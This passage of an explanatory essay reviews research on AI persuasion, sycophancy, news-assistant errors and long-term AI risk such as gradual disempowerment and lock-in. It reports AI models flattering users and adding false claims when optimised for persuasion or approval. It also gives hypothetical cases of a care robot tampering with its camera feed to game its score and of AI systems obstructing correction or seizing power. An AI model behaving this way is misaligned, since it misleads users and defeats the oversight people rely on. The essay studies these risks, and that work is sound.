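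One part of the study closely resembles the process that worries Christiano. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then used best-of-n selection to pick the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 options at every turn. For the open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers had not asked for less accuracy, and both the optimisation and the damage were mild.

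Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most effective model, instructions and training could shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. In each such conversation, the AI made about 22 checkable claims, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than six, of which 16% were inaccurate. So a participant would have heard six or seven false claims instead of about one.

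The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones had an extra effect. The inaccuracies probably arise because a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of well-supported ones and adds doubtful ones. This resembles the teacher who gave up discussion for examined topics, because persuasion rewards the number of claims but not their accuracy.

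Related experiments covered real elections. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than traditional video adverts typically do. Two commentators quoted in a Nature Asia press release (2025) observed that the models could spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when explicitly told to stay truthful. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in a real campaign might differ.

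### Experts against machines

Political campaigns already employ skilled people to change minds, so AI adds most to the danger if it can persuade better than they can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

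In a separate test, canvassers and AI asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared.

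When the AI had to slow down, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about 7. Their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up".

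These are the best available data on the gap between feeling informed and being informed. They suggest that if a company trained a model on how much users felt they had learned, the training would reward making many claims and hardly penalise false ones. But the link between claims and feeling informed is a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomly vary how many claims were false. They also didn't test people on the facts afterwards, and someone who hears 30 true claims and seven false ones may still know more than before.

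### Choosing which facts to tell

Fact-checkers can miss a misleading message if every statement in it is true. Suppose a company won a road contract after giving money to the mayor's campaign, and its bid wasn't the lowest. A reader who learns only these facts will probably suspect corruption. A reader who also learns that every bidder gave the same amount, and that the lowest bidder had just gone bankrupt, has little reason to. The accuracy figures in the persuasion experiments may therefore understate how much the conversations misled people.

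*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a search problem. A speaker has a list of true facts and wants a listener to believe some claim with at least a chosen level of confidence, say 80%. The listener updates sensibly on whatever the speaker reports. The problem is to determine whether any selection of the facts would raise the listener's confidence to that level.

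Each fact can change what the others suggest, so the speaker can't judge them one at a time. With 30 facts there are more than a billion possible selections. Wojtowicz argues that the problem is *NP-complete*, a computer science term for problems whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, can take an enormous time to find. Once somebody supplies a good selection, the listener can easily see that it supports the claim. Wojtowicz thinks this helps to explain why people accept stories from others even when all the facts are public, and why law, advertising and politics have needed so much skilled labour. He cites a 1995 estimate that persuasion makes up a quarter of GDP.

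Wojtowicz's proof contained a mistake. It used the case in which the listener must become completely certain, and Grastien (2025) showed in *Complexity Results of Persuasion* that this case is easy. The speaker only has to report everything, because if all the facts together don't establish the claim, no selection of them will. Grastien then gave a different proof that the problem is hard in general, so Wojtowicz's main idea still holds.

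The result describes the worst case, and many real cases are far easier. Wojtowicz notes that a speaker can sometimes just cherry-pick. An investor who wants to look skilled, for example, only has to report her best years. The problem is as hard in principle for a computer as for a press officer, so the theory doesn't predict that AI will always find a persuasive story. But it does suggest that a campaign using AI can examine far more combinations of facts than its staff could for the same money.

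Readers who suspect the story about the mayor could use an AI assistant to do much of the work of finding what it left out. Easier searching therefore helps both people who mislead and people who want to check. It helps readers less if the company behind their assistant trains it to make them feel satisfied, because a reader who already feels informed may never ask what is missing.

### Errors in answers about the news

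In 2025, 7% of online news consumers got news from AI assistants, according to the Sofia Globe, citing the Reuters Institute. That year, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a test of these assistants with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

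| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Significant problem with sources | 31% |
| Major problem with accuracy | 20% |

Problems with sources included crediting a broadcaster with a false claim it never made. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, but in fewer than 25% of any other assistant's. According to ASIS International, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the comparable part of the new one.

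The judges worked for news organisations that compete with the assistants for readers, and they may have been strict about how an assistant credited their own work. They could also compare an answer with reporting they knew well, which ordinary users rarely do. The audit therefore measures accuracy rather than user satisfaction. It shows that the answers contained many errors, but not that training on audience response caused them.

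Plain errors and optimised falsehoods have different causes. An assistant that names last year's health minister as the current one may have old information. Its mistake doesn't please anyone, and fresher data should fix it. An optimised falsehood favours whatever the training rewarded. If an assistant tells the minister's supporters that she is popular and her opponents that she is hated, better data won't help, because the assistant may already have the polling figures.

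Researchers could distinguish errors caused by optimisation from plain error by asking the same question in differently loaded words and checking whether the errors change with the wording. They could also compare a model's answers before and after its developer trained it on users' ratings. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists sycophancy and an over-confident tone among the problems journalists identified. Those could come from optimisation. OpenAI found that thumbs-up ratings had helped to make GPT-4o flatter its users. Most of the problems with sources and outdated facts look more like plain error.

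Advertising could add to the pressure that optimisation creates towards falsehood, because sales show up in data almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Salvi and co-authors as evidence that chatbots can persuade people to buy things. A company that trained its assistant on sales would be repeating El and Zou's sales experiment with real customers. Those customers might have trouble telling a paid recommendation from a disinterested one if both appeared within a helpful explanation. Consumer law limits outright lies about products, but a misleading selection of true facts is harder to challenge.

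AI also writes a growing share of social-media posts, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. People once had to write the angry posts that score best in engagement-based rankings. A company or campaign can now generate hundreds of versions of a post, publish them and keep whichever gets the most comments. El and Zou's results suggest that some of the winners would be less accurate than the originals, but we can't tell how many because the users were simulated.

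### Evidence that AI can inform people

The techniques that mislead people can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment published in *Science* by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people who believed a conspiracy theory described it to a language model, along with the evidence they found convincing. The model argued against the theory with specific facts that addressed each person's evidence, which a generic leaflet couldn't have done. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The result goes against the view that people with firm beliefs ignore facts, and it shows that a conversation can be both persuasive and accurate.

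Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The earlier success therefore depended on the researchers' instructions, and someone else could give the models different ones. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that when participants thought ChatGPT was politically biased, it was less able to persuade them to replace economic misconceptions with the view that most academic economists hold. Such suspicion can protect people from propaganda, but it can also make an accurate assistant less able to correct their mistakes.

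Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study by Lennart Luettgau and co-authors, which found that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as their own internet searches did. Knowledge is the outcome that matters for Amira, and the finding suggests that ordinary assistants, which nobody has told to persuade her, can leave her knowing more. We can't tell from this study what would happen if a company trained the assistant to maximise her approval.

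AI systems also seem able to be truthful without becoming much less persuasive. If false claims persuade no better than true ones, a campaign gains little by lying, and a developer can remove the lies without losing much persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, training on examples of successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasion about the same. When the researchers gave all the models the same later training, the larger ones were also more accurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, although others were much less accurate.

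This is good evidence against the idea that the market must push AI towards falsehood. The pressure arises because checking 37 claims takes more work than producing them, and a persuader who skips the checks loses little if the audience can't tell. A developer can train for truthfulness, but the aim of persuading people doesn't by itself give it a reason to.

Demand from readers could give news services a reason to be accurate. A trader who acts on a false report loses money, so she will pay for a reliable service and leave one that misleads her. A voter who believes a false report about an incinerator loses much less, because her vote will almost never decide the result. She may still want the truth, but she has little reason to spend an evening checking. Even if she were willing to pay for accuracy, she would have to recognise it, and the participants in the 2026 experiments mostly couldn't.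 Published audits can help by giving readers a measure that doesn't depend on their own impressions. The assistants' scores improved between the BBC's first audit and the EBU's, though this doesn't show that the first audit caused the improvement.

### From a conversation to a misled society

A conversation with a persuasive AI may have little influence on someone's views by the next election. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

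People may talk to an assistant every day, however, and nobody knows how the effects of repeated conversations combine. If the lasting effects of 12 conversations added up, they would total about 23 points, which would be a powerful influence on public opinion. If each conversation only refreshed the effect of the last, the total would stay at about two points, a slight influence. Experiments with a single conversation can't show which is right.

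It is also unclear how many people would take part without payment. The conversations that worked best lasted a median of 14 minutes and were full of facts about public policy. A campaign might persuade more voters with a weak message that millions see than with a strong argument that few people finish. But people who ask an assistant about the news have already chosen to talk to it, so a company that wanted to influence them wouldn't need to win their attention first.

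Even large effects on individuals might cancel out across a society. If two parties have equally good systems, each may win back the voters it loses to the other. Their supporters could still end up with more false beliefs, since the competition would reward the parties for making many claims but not for checking them. But people already hear selective and misleading claims from human campaigners. Replacing those campaigners with AI could make public debate more accurate or less accurate, depending on how developers train the systems. If one company supplies both parties, it could also favour one party by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

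The evidence is thinnest on what people end up knowing. El and Zou counted false messages, and the persuasion experiments measured opinions and the feeling of having learned something. Neither tested what readers knew after their assistant had been trained for months on their approval. A company could test this by randomly giving some users an assistant trained on ratings and others one trained for accuracy, then paying outside examiners to quiz both groups a year later. If the first group felt better informed but scored worse, that would establish the central step from these experiments to a society misled by its media. It wouldn't show whether newspapers, schools and arguments with friends would correct the mistakes.

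## Whether a society could change course, and how bad it would be if it could not

A flawed metric does lasting harm only if people keep using it. OpenAI took days to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users, while Facebook took more than two years to correct part of its ranking formula. Delay matters because people can lose the ability to fix the problem. Suppose a police force hands its patrols to an AI system, closes its training college and loses 15% of its remaining experienced officers each year. If it finds out after two years that the system has been hiding crimes, 72% of its original experienced officers can still take over. After six years 38% are left, and after 15 years 9%.

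Even then, the force could reopen the college and rebuild over a decade or so. The loss would last only if something also stopped people from making that slow, expensive repair.

### Five causes of lock-in

Clarke describes five things that could keep bad proxies in place: competition, regulatory capture, real ambiguity about whether things are getting worse, dependence, and opposition by the AI systems themselves.

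Competition keeps organisations from stopping even when they would prefer to, as it did the boards in the production web story, because any firm that abandons a profitable proxy alone loses customers to its rivals. Christiano expected competition to affect countries too. He thought some states might put on the brakes, but that they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

Regulatory capture happens when people who profit from a proxy persuade governments to leave it alone. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when politicians wanted new rules on user data and misinformation. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that technology companies also know more about their systems than officials do, and can attract the best staff with much higher salaries. Officials also face the *Collingridge dilemma*, which is that a new technology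 is easiest to change early on, when its effects are still hard to foresee, and has become hard to change by the time everyone can see them.

When it is unclear whether things are getting better or worse, people with numbers have an advantage in the argument. A mayor can point to a 30% fall in reported crime, while a resident who thinks the police have stopped listening may have only a vague feeling. The mayor may also be partly right, just as people in Christiano's scenario do get richer for a while.

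To explain dependence, Clarke imagines researchers discovering that using electricity will eventually make the future worse. People would probably look for ways to modify the grid and for mistakes in the research, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. A society that relied on AI to run its hospitals and courts would be in a similar position, especially if it had closed its medical and law schools to save money.

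The AI systems could obstruct a repair just by continuing to do their jobs, as in the police scenario, where they keep reported crime falling by hiding failures. Clarke thinks more general systems could go further, for example by dividing their opponents' attention between many issues or cutting funds for research on alternatives.

The first three causes mainly delay action, and Clarke relies on dependence and opposition to explain why the delay might become permanent. Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, also gave those two as his reasons for expecting lock-in. But they have the least evidence. Competition, lobbying and honest disagreement regularly slow reforms, whereas no AI system has yet prevented a society from replacing a metric.

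### Climate change, farming and New Zealand

Clarke looks for the same causes in three historical cases.

| Case | Causes he identifies | What made the change hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Competition, capture, ambiguity | Physical changes to the climate |
| The adoption of farming | Competition, dependence | Larger populations and lost skills |
| The colonisation of New Zealand | Competition, ambiguity, opposition | The settlers' land, laws and armed force |

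For decades, electricity companies earned more by burning fossil fuels than by avoiding them, and any company that stopped alone risked losing business to competitors. Scientists did not reach a consensus that human emissions were contributing to climate change until the 1990s. From 2010, five large oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union, according to Clarke. By the time governments acted, some of the damage was irreversible.

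The comparison with AI fails at the last step, because warming will persist for physical reasons even if everybody agrees to stop burning coal, whereas a bad proxy persists only while people or machines keep using it. But climate change is the easier case in one respect, because temperature measurements eventually settled much of the argument, and nobody has an equivalent way to measure whether citizens still understand their own society.

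Farming may have made the average life worse for thousands of years. Denser settlements spread epidemics, and farm work strained people's bodies. Diets may also have worsened, although researchers dispute the evidence from skeletons. But farming communities could feed many more people, and their numbers let them displace hunter-gatherers. After several generations, a farming village couldn't go back, because hunting and gathering could no longer feed everyone and few people remembered how to do it.

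This is good evidence that competition can spread a way of life that people might not have chosen, but weaker evidence of lasting harm. Farming societies still needed human work at almost every stage, so their members kept some bargaining power. Farming trapped people, but it also gave them ways to improve their situation, and their descendants eventually became healthier and richer than hunter-gatherers had been.

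Clarke considers New Zealand a fairly close analogy, and Shah agrees that it fits surprisingly well. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there. They welcomed most early contact with the British, who sold them metal tools and guns. A tribe that refused to trade risked destruction by neighbours with guns, as happened in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had a strong reason to sell land for weapons. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers.

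Once established, the settlers no longer needed Māori goodwill to get what they wanted. They broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more under an 1863 act, and fought a series of wars. By 1872 they had a large influence over the country's future, and Māori values have since been only one of many influences on it.

The case shows how a group can lose control through a process even if it gains from every step. But the settlers were people with their own aims from the beginning, and they were backed by an empire. They resemble the influence-seeking systems in Part II of Christiano's post more than the proxy-driven systems in Part I. The Māori also had no way to test the settlers in advance or alter what they wanted, whereas developers can test and retrain an AI system, at least until it becomes able to resist.

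Clarke says that his cases are far from decisive, and suggests looking for others in which the same causes did not produce lock-in. The response to ozone depletion is a promising candidate. Companies made money from the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and some of them disputed the science, yet in 1987 governments agreed to phase the chemicals out. They were helped by manufacturers' ability to develop substitutes. A society that wants to abandon a bad proxy will find it much easier if someone has already tested a better one.

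Clarke thinks the causes would be stronger with AI than in his three cases. AI-generated misinformation could split the attention of people trying to agree on what is wrong, even if it convinced none of them. An economy run mainly by AI would also be the first that didn't need most people's work. He is less sure what effect the speed of the harm would have. People have time to respond to slow harms but often ignore them, as they did with climate change. Fast harms get attention, but the first serious warning may come too late.

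### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are more concerned that institutions will stop depending on people than that people will come to depend on machines, which is Clarke's fourth cause. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work and cooperation. The second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

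People have money to spend mainly because employers need their labour. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it today. A coffee company therefore has to please customers who earned their money by being useful to some other company. If AI replaces most human labour, companies will by default stop paying most people, and their most important customers may be other automated companies.

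Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to educate its people and keep them productive. *Rentier states*, which get much of their revenue from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens and often give them less say. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government living on taxes from AI companies would do the same. That outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, but Norway's government still needs people to run its offices and defend the country. An automated force might obey an order to fire on a crowd that soldiers and police officers could refuse.

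The argument about culture is that AI could help harmful ideologies survive. Such ideologies have always existed, but one that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, a harmful ideology could keep spreading however badly its human followers fared.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. It is *relative* when people remain rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, and *absolute* when they struggle to meet their basic needs. The first can lead to the second. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which people control 95 and automated companies accountable to nobody control 5. After a long boom, it produces 5,000 units and people control 10%, so their income has risen from 95 to 500. But if everyone spends the same fraction of income on land, people can now afford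 only 10% of the land, down from 95%. They could buy excellent medicine and entertainment and still struggle to pay for the land that grows their food.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from the economy, or on voters to protect them from the state, can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it makes up for lost wages. But citizens who once funded the government now depend on it for money, so they have less power to resist if it stops serving them. Companies can also use their new wealth to influence both the government and public opinion.

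This could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. It could also happen without a bad proxy, but the two arguments support each other. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue whatever institutions already reward, including things that are bad for people. An institution that neglects something people value will be harder to correct once it no longer needs their work or consent.

### Critics of gradual disempowerment

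*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper, praises its point about culture but doubts its main conclusion. It argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding the power. A retired teacher who owns shares, for example, can keep her influence without a job if her AI adviser serves her, because it can invest as skilfully as anyone's, vote her shares and warn her about politicians who want to take them. People who own no shares are in a much weaker position, but then other people hold the power, and the problem is the more familiar one of inequality.

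Defenders of the paper answer that her shares are worth something only while the state protects them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but the retired teacher could not if AI had taken all the jobs. They also say that formal authority can become empty. The British government still collects taxes in the king's name, though monarchs have long had no real say over them. Critics point out that English kings knew they were losing power. Parliament's supporters executed one king and drove out another, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this.

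Much of this dispute is about whom the systems serve. A ministry's AI could be perfectly aligned with the ministry, protecting its budget and improving its published figures, and still not serve the minister or the public. The teacher's adviser helps her only if someone trained it to put her interests before those of the bank that supplies it. Kulveit and colleagues don't establish that AI will serve institutions when their interests conflict with people's, but their critics often assume that it will serve people.

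Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat society as passive. He complains that every feedback loop in *Gradual Disempowerment* and in a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes matters worse. In real societies, people who feel threatened organise, strike, vote and sometimes revolt. Their beliefs about the future also have effects, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Jedlička uses *social singularity* to mean a sudden social upheaval that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI, whether or not it arrives.

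A smooth slide into powerlessness is only one of many possibilities, and Kulveit and colleagues also consider protest and revolution. They expect both to become less effective once a government has AI surveillance and automated forces that can stop unrest before it spreads. Resistance would therefore be most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need people. But conflict could also hasten the loss of power that protesters fear, because a government that distrusts its police has another reason to automate policing.

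Another criticism, made in *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, is that the paper's framework assumes today's institutions serve people well enough for corrective feedback to work. If they already serve people badly, preserving the existing feedback won't be enough. The same piece describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that puts more weight on human ability. In Sahoo's account, people are slower than AI, so institutions delegate more to it. People then lose the skills they no longer practise, until they can't effectively resist.

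Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to catch the problem early by tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people create themselves. These would be useful warnings, but they are also proxies. If regulators punished companies for letting AI make too many decisions, companies could hire people to approve each decision without reading it, and researchers would then record far more human control than there was.

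### Whether people would repair the damage in time

Carl Shulman objected to Part I, arguing that a partly controlled society would not last, because people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to repair the damage or lose nearly all control. He could imagine one lasting mixture, in which countries had different fates. For example, AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI and robot army, and both kinds of state might coexist.

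Christiano thought that people would probably solve enough of alignment, even if not all of it, to build AI systems that helped defend them against other AI systems. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late. In a later comment, he called the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" a form of misaligned power-seeking, and said that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become locked in. This is close to Shulman's view. If Christiano is right, bad proxies weaken people's control for a time, and AI systems that hold on to power then make the loss permanent.

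Shulman's argument is strong where people agree that something is wrong and the owners of the best AI want to fix it. These conditions can fail even when the technology is good enough. In 2018 Facebook's staff quickly found a partial remedy for the harm their ranking was doing, but the company limited its use because it feared losing engagement. A perfectly obedient AI would have helped the company limit the remedy. Half-aligned AI would probably be used first to repair the failures that cost its owners money.

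Shah objected that AI will improve human reasoning as well as compete with it. Christiano had been promoting that approach himself, and Part I describes what happens if such efforts fail. Whether they succeed depends on what developers train the systems to do. A city council that asks an AI to examine its policing figures might learn within an hour that burglary reports have fallen much faster than insurance claims, but not if training has led the AI to give answers that please councillors. Better advice also helps only those who ask for it and are willing to act on it.

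Six years before *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit gave another reason for careful optimism in the discussion of Christiano's post. He suggested that human values might be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and beliefs about how the world works. If so, sufficiently rich proxies could represent what people care about. He added that he didn't know whether this was true, or would remain true as the systems grew.

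*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, forecasts slow adoption, which would leave society much more time to correct course than Christiano assumed. But Christiano wrote that he was "scared even if we have several years".

Electricity took decades to spread, but slow adoption did not prevent dependence, and no modern city could now do without it. That dependence did not lock in the early, dangerous ways of supplying it, however. Unregulated power lines killed a number of people in New York in the late 19th century, and the city could make its wiring safer without giving up electric light. Slow adoption of AI should help in the same way if people can see the harm and change one part of the system at a time, but it helps less with harm that nobody notices for a generation.

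Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that the failure had already begun. In a comment on Christiano's post, he wrote that he saw little ability left in our civilisation to achieve anything that can't be measured in a short feedback loop, and that machine learning had made an old problem much worse. Police forces, hospitals and social-media companies have all pursued their metrics at the expense of their purposes, which supports part of his view. But police investigators confirmed the false crime records in Brooklyn, and researchers worked with a developer to correct the health algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients, which suggests that the damage is not yet permanent. His remark is more worrying as a comment on the future, because a society that already finds such repairs difficult has less capacity to lose.

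### Misdirected wealth, lost control and extinction

Clarke lists four possible outcomes if people failed to change course, ranging from a very good world that still falls short of what it could have been to human extinction.

| Outcome | Compared with life today |
|---|---|
| People correct the proxies along the way, and AI helps them to live fairly worthwhile lives | Much better |
| People keep some influence, but can use only 1% of the resources in space that humanity might have reached | Better |
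| People have no disease or ageing, but also no real freedom or understanding, and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds | Worse |
| AI systems become vastly more powerful than people, who slowly die out | Much worse |

Clarke thinks Christiano had something like the second outcome in mind, but he sees no clear reason why it should be the most likely. People who call this outcome a catastrophe are comparing it with what humanity might otherwise have achieved. The term is still strange, since 1% of such enormous resources could make everyone alive today rich. But the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and a comfortable society that has permanently lost most of its choices could fit that definition. Someone who cares mainly about whether people live good lives would be far less troubled by the second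 outcome than by the third.

The third outcome is also hard to judge. Clarke describes the virtual worlds as unrewarding, but the people in them might say they were very satisfied. An observer would have to decide whether to believe them, given that the systems entertaining them had been trained to make people report satisfaction.

Shulman and Christiano disagreed about how visible the disaster would be. In Part I, Christiano expected no killing in the near term, because developers could train systems to act in ways that look acceptable on video, and nobody would accept a video of a massacre. He thought the videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong, because the real problem would involve facts too complicated for people to understand.

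Shulman reminded Christiano of his earlier writing, in which a system scored on what its cameras show learns to tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through intermediate stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI could recognise and training could penalise. Suppose a care robot can earn a perfect score by replacing its video feed with an old recording. It must first gain access to the feed, and a monitoring system that notices the attempt can lower its score long before the plan succeeds. This reply works as long as the monitor can understand what the robot is doing. Christiano expected overt failures, including tampering and killing, to become possible eventually.

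Donald Hobson, who commented on both posts, rejected the idea of a mild final state. He argued in 2020 that almost any easily measured goal, if systems optimise it hard enough, leads to a universe full of "molecular smiley faces". A law-enforcement AI might begin with education and the removal of lead pollution, which both reduce crime. But no sharp line separates these policies from rewiring people's brains to make them perfectly obedient. He thought people would survive only if some powerful system aimed to keep them alive, because otherwise the systems would find a better use for their atoms. He added that things might go wrong for decades, with people still alive, before the world reached that final state.

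A year earlier, Hobson had expected much less harm. He was then considering systems that learn by trial and error and can act only within a limited range, such as software that controls a city's traffic lights. That software might make cars drive in circles so they didn't count as part of a traffic jam, but it wouldn't hack another city's lights. Each obvious failure would cause a public outcry and make people slower to trust the next system. He expected the results to be no worse aligned than modern capitalism.

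His two comments are compatible because they concern different kinds of system. The earlier prediction holds while people can recognise failures and switch systems off. The later one requires systems that can rearrange the physical world, that maximise something without limit, and that nobody has given an effective reason to keep people alive. Christiano thought a badly chosen objective was unlikely to leave out such a reason, because killing everyone is so easy to forbid. He worried about extinction mainly because of the influence-seeking systems in Part II.

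People could also die out without any system intending it. In the absolute form of disempowerment, automated companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive this for long, and knows of no good solution. This route to extinction depends on people losing their legal and political protection as well as their income, because a government that still answered to its citizens could reserve farmland for them at very little cost to a much larger economy.

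There are few expert estimates of how likely any of this is. In 2021 Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of researchers who work on AI safety and governance. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have led to it, including the one in Part I of Christiano's post. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers. Because they were told to assume a catastrophe, their answers don't indicate how likely one is. In a more recent and much larger survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) asked about extinction and similarly severe, permanent disempowerment in the same question, so it is impossible to tell how many respondents were thinking of a world like the one in Part I.

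### Several harms at once

All these scenarios would be more dangerous in a society already struggling with other problems. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, examines what could happen if AI caused many harms at once, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the spread of biological weapons. He argues that these harms together could do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

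Suppose a government has enough experts to deal with ten emergencies a year. An emergency costs £1 million if they deal with it and £5 million if they can't. If eight cyberattacks and six disease outbreaks happen in separate years, with no other emergencies, they cost £8 million and £6 million. If all 14 happen in the same year, the experts can't deal with four of them, and the total is £30 million instead of £14 million.

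Bales describes four ways in which AI could weaken a society's ability to respond:

- Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest, especially if ambitious people who can't join the elite try to overthrow it.
- Frequent emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid left British health services with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Wealthy people could protect themselves from many of the harms, and so have less reason to use their power to stop them.
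- Disinformation and rapid change could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

The last two strengthen Clarke's causes directly, since they add to regulatory capture and ambiguity. Less obviously, exhausted institutions will also leave bad proxies in place for longer, because they will attend last to slow harms with reassuring figures. A government that spends the whole year dealing with attacks and outbreaks, for example, is unlikely to investigate a school system whose results are improving.

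Bad proxies can also create emergencies. Clarke imagines a health system that follows an algorithm designed to minimise deaths in the short term. During a pandemic, the algorithm might recommend a complete lockdown, and the effects on mental health and prosperity might later cause more deaths than the lockdown prevented. Even a temporary failure like this could leave a society less able to cope with the next danger.

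Bales sees three ways the combined harms could end in an existential catastrophe. A small group of people could gain lasting control, AI systems could come to make most of the important decisions, or AI systems could deliberately seize power. Proxies matter most in the second case. He gives the example of an academic judged by her citation count, who could raise it by publishing errors for others to correct. AI systems that pursued such targets more skilfully than people do could cause harm on a larger scale. Competition would add to the damage, because many systems would work for rival companies or countries and might waste resources on conflicts that left everyone worse off.

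The three outcomes can also lead to one another. An AI system would need less skill and ambition to take over if people had already given it control of most institutions. A divided and exhausted society would also be slower to recognise the attempt. Bales therefore thinks a takeover is more plausible during such a crisis than it is today. If he is right, a bad proxy that never threatened anyone's life could still make extinction more likely.

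He describes what could happen but doesn't estimate how probable it is. He compares his method to how NASA studies possible failures of a space mission without claiming they will occur. He deliberately concentrates on interactions that make things worse, although he acknowledges that others could help. For instance, a dramatic accident with an AI system might persuade governments to regulate AI carefully enough to prevent several of the other harms.
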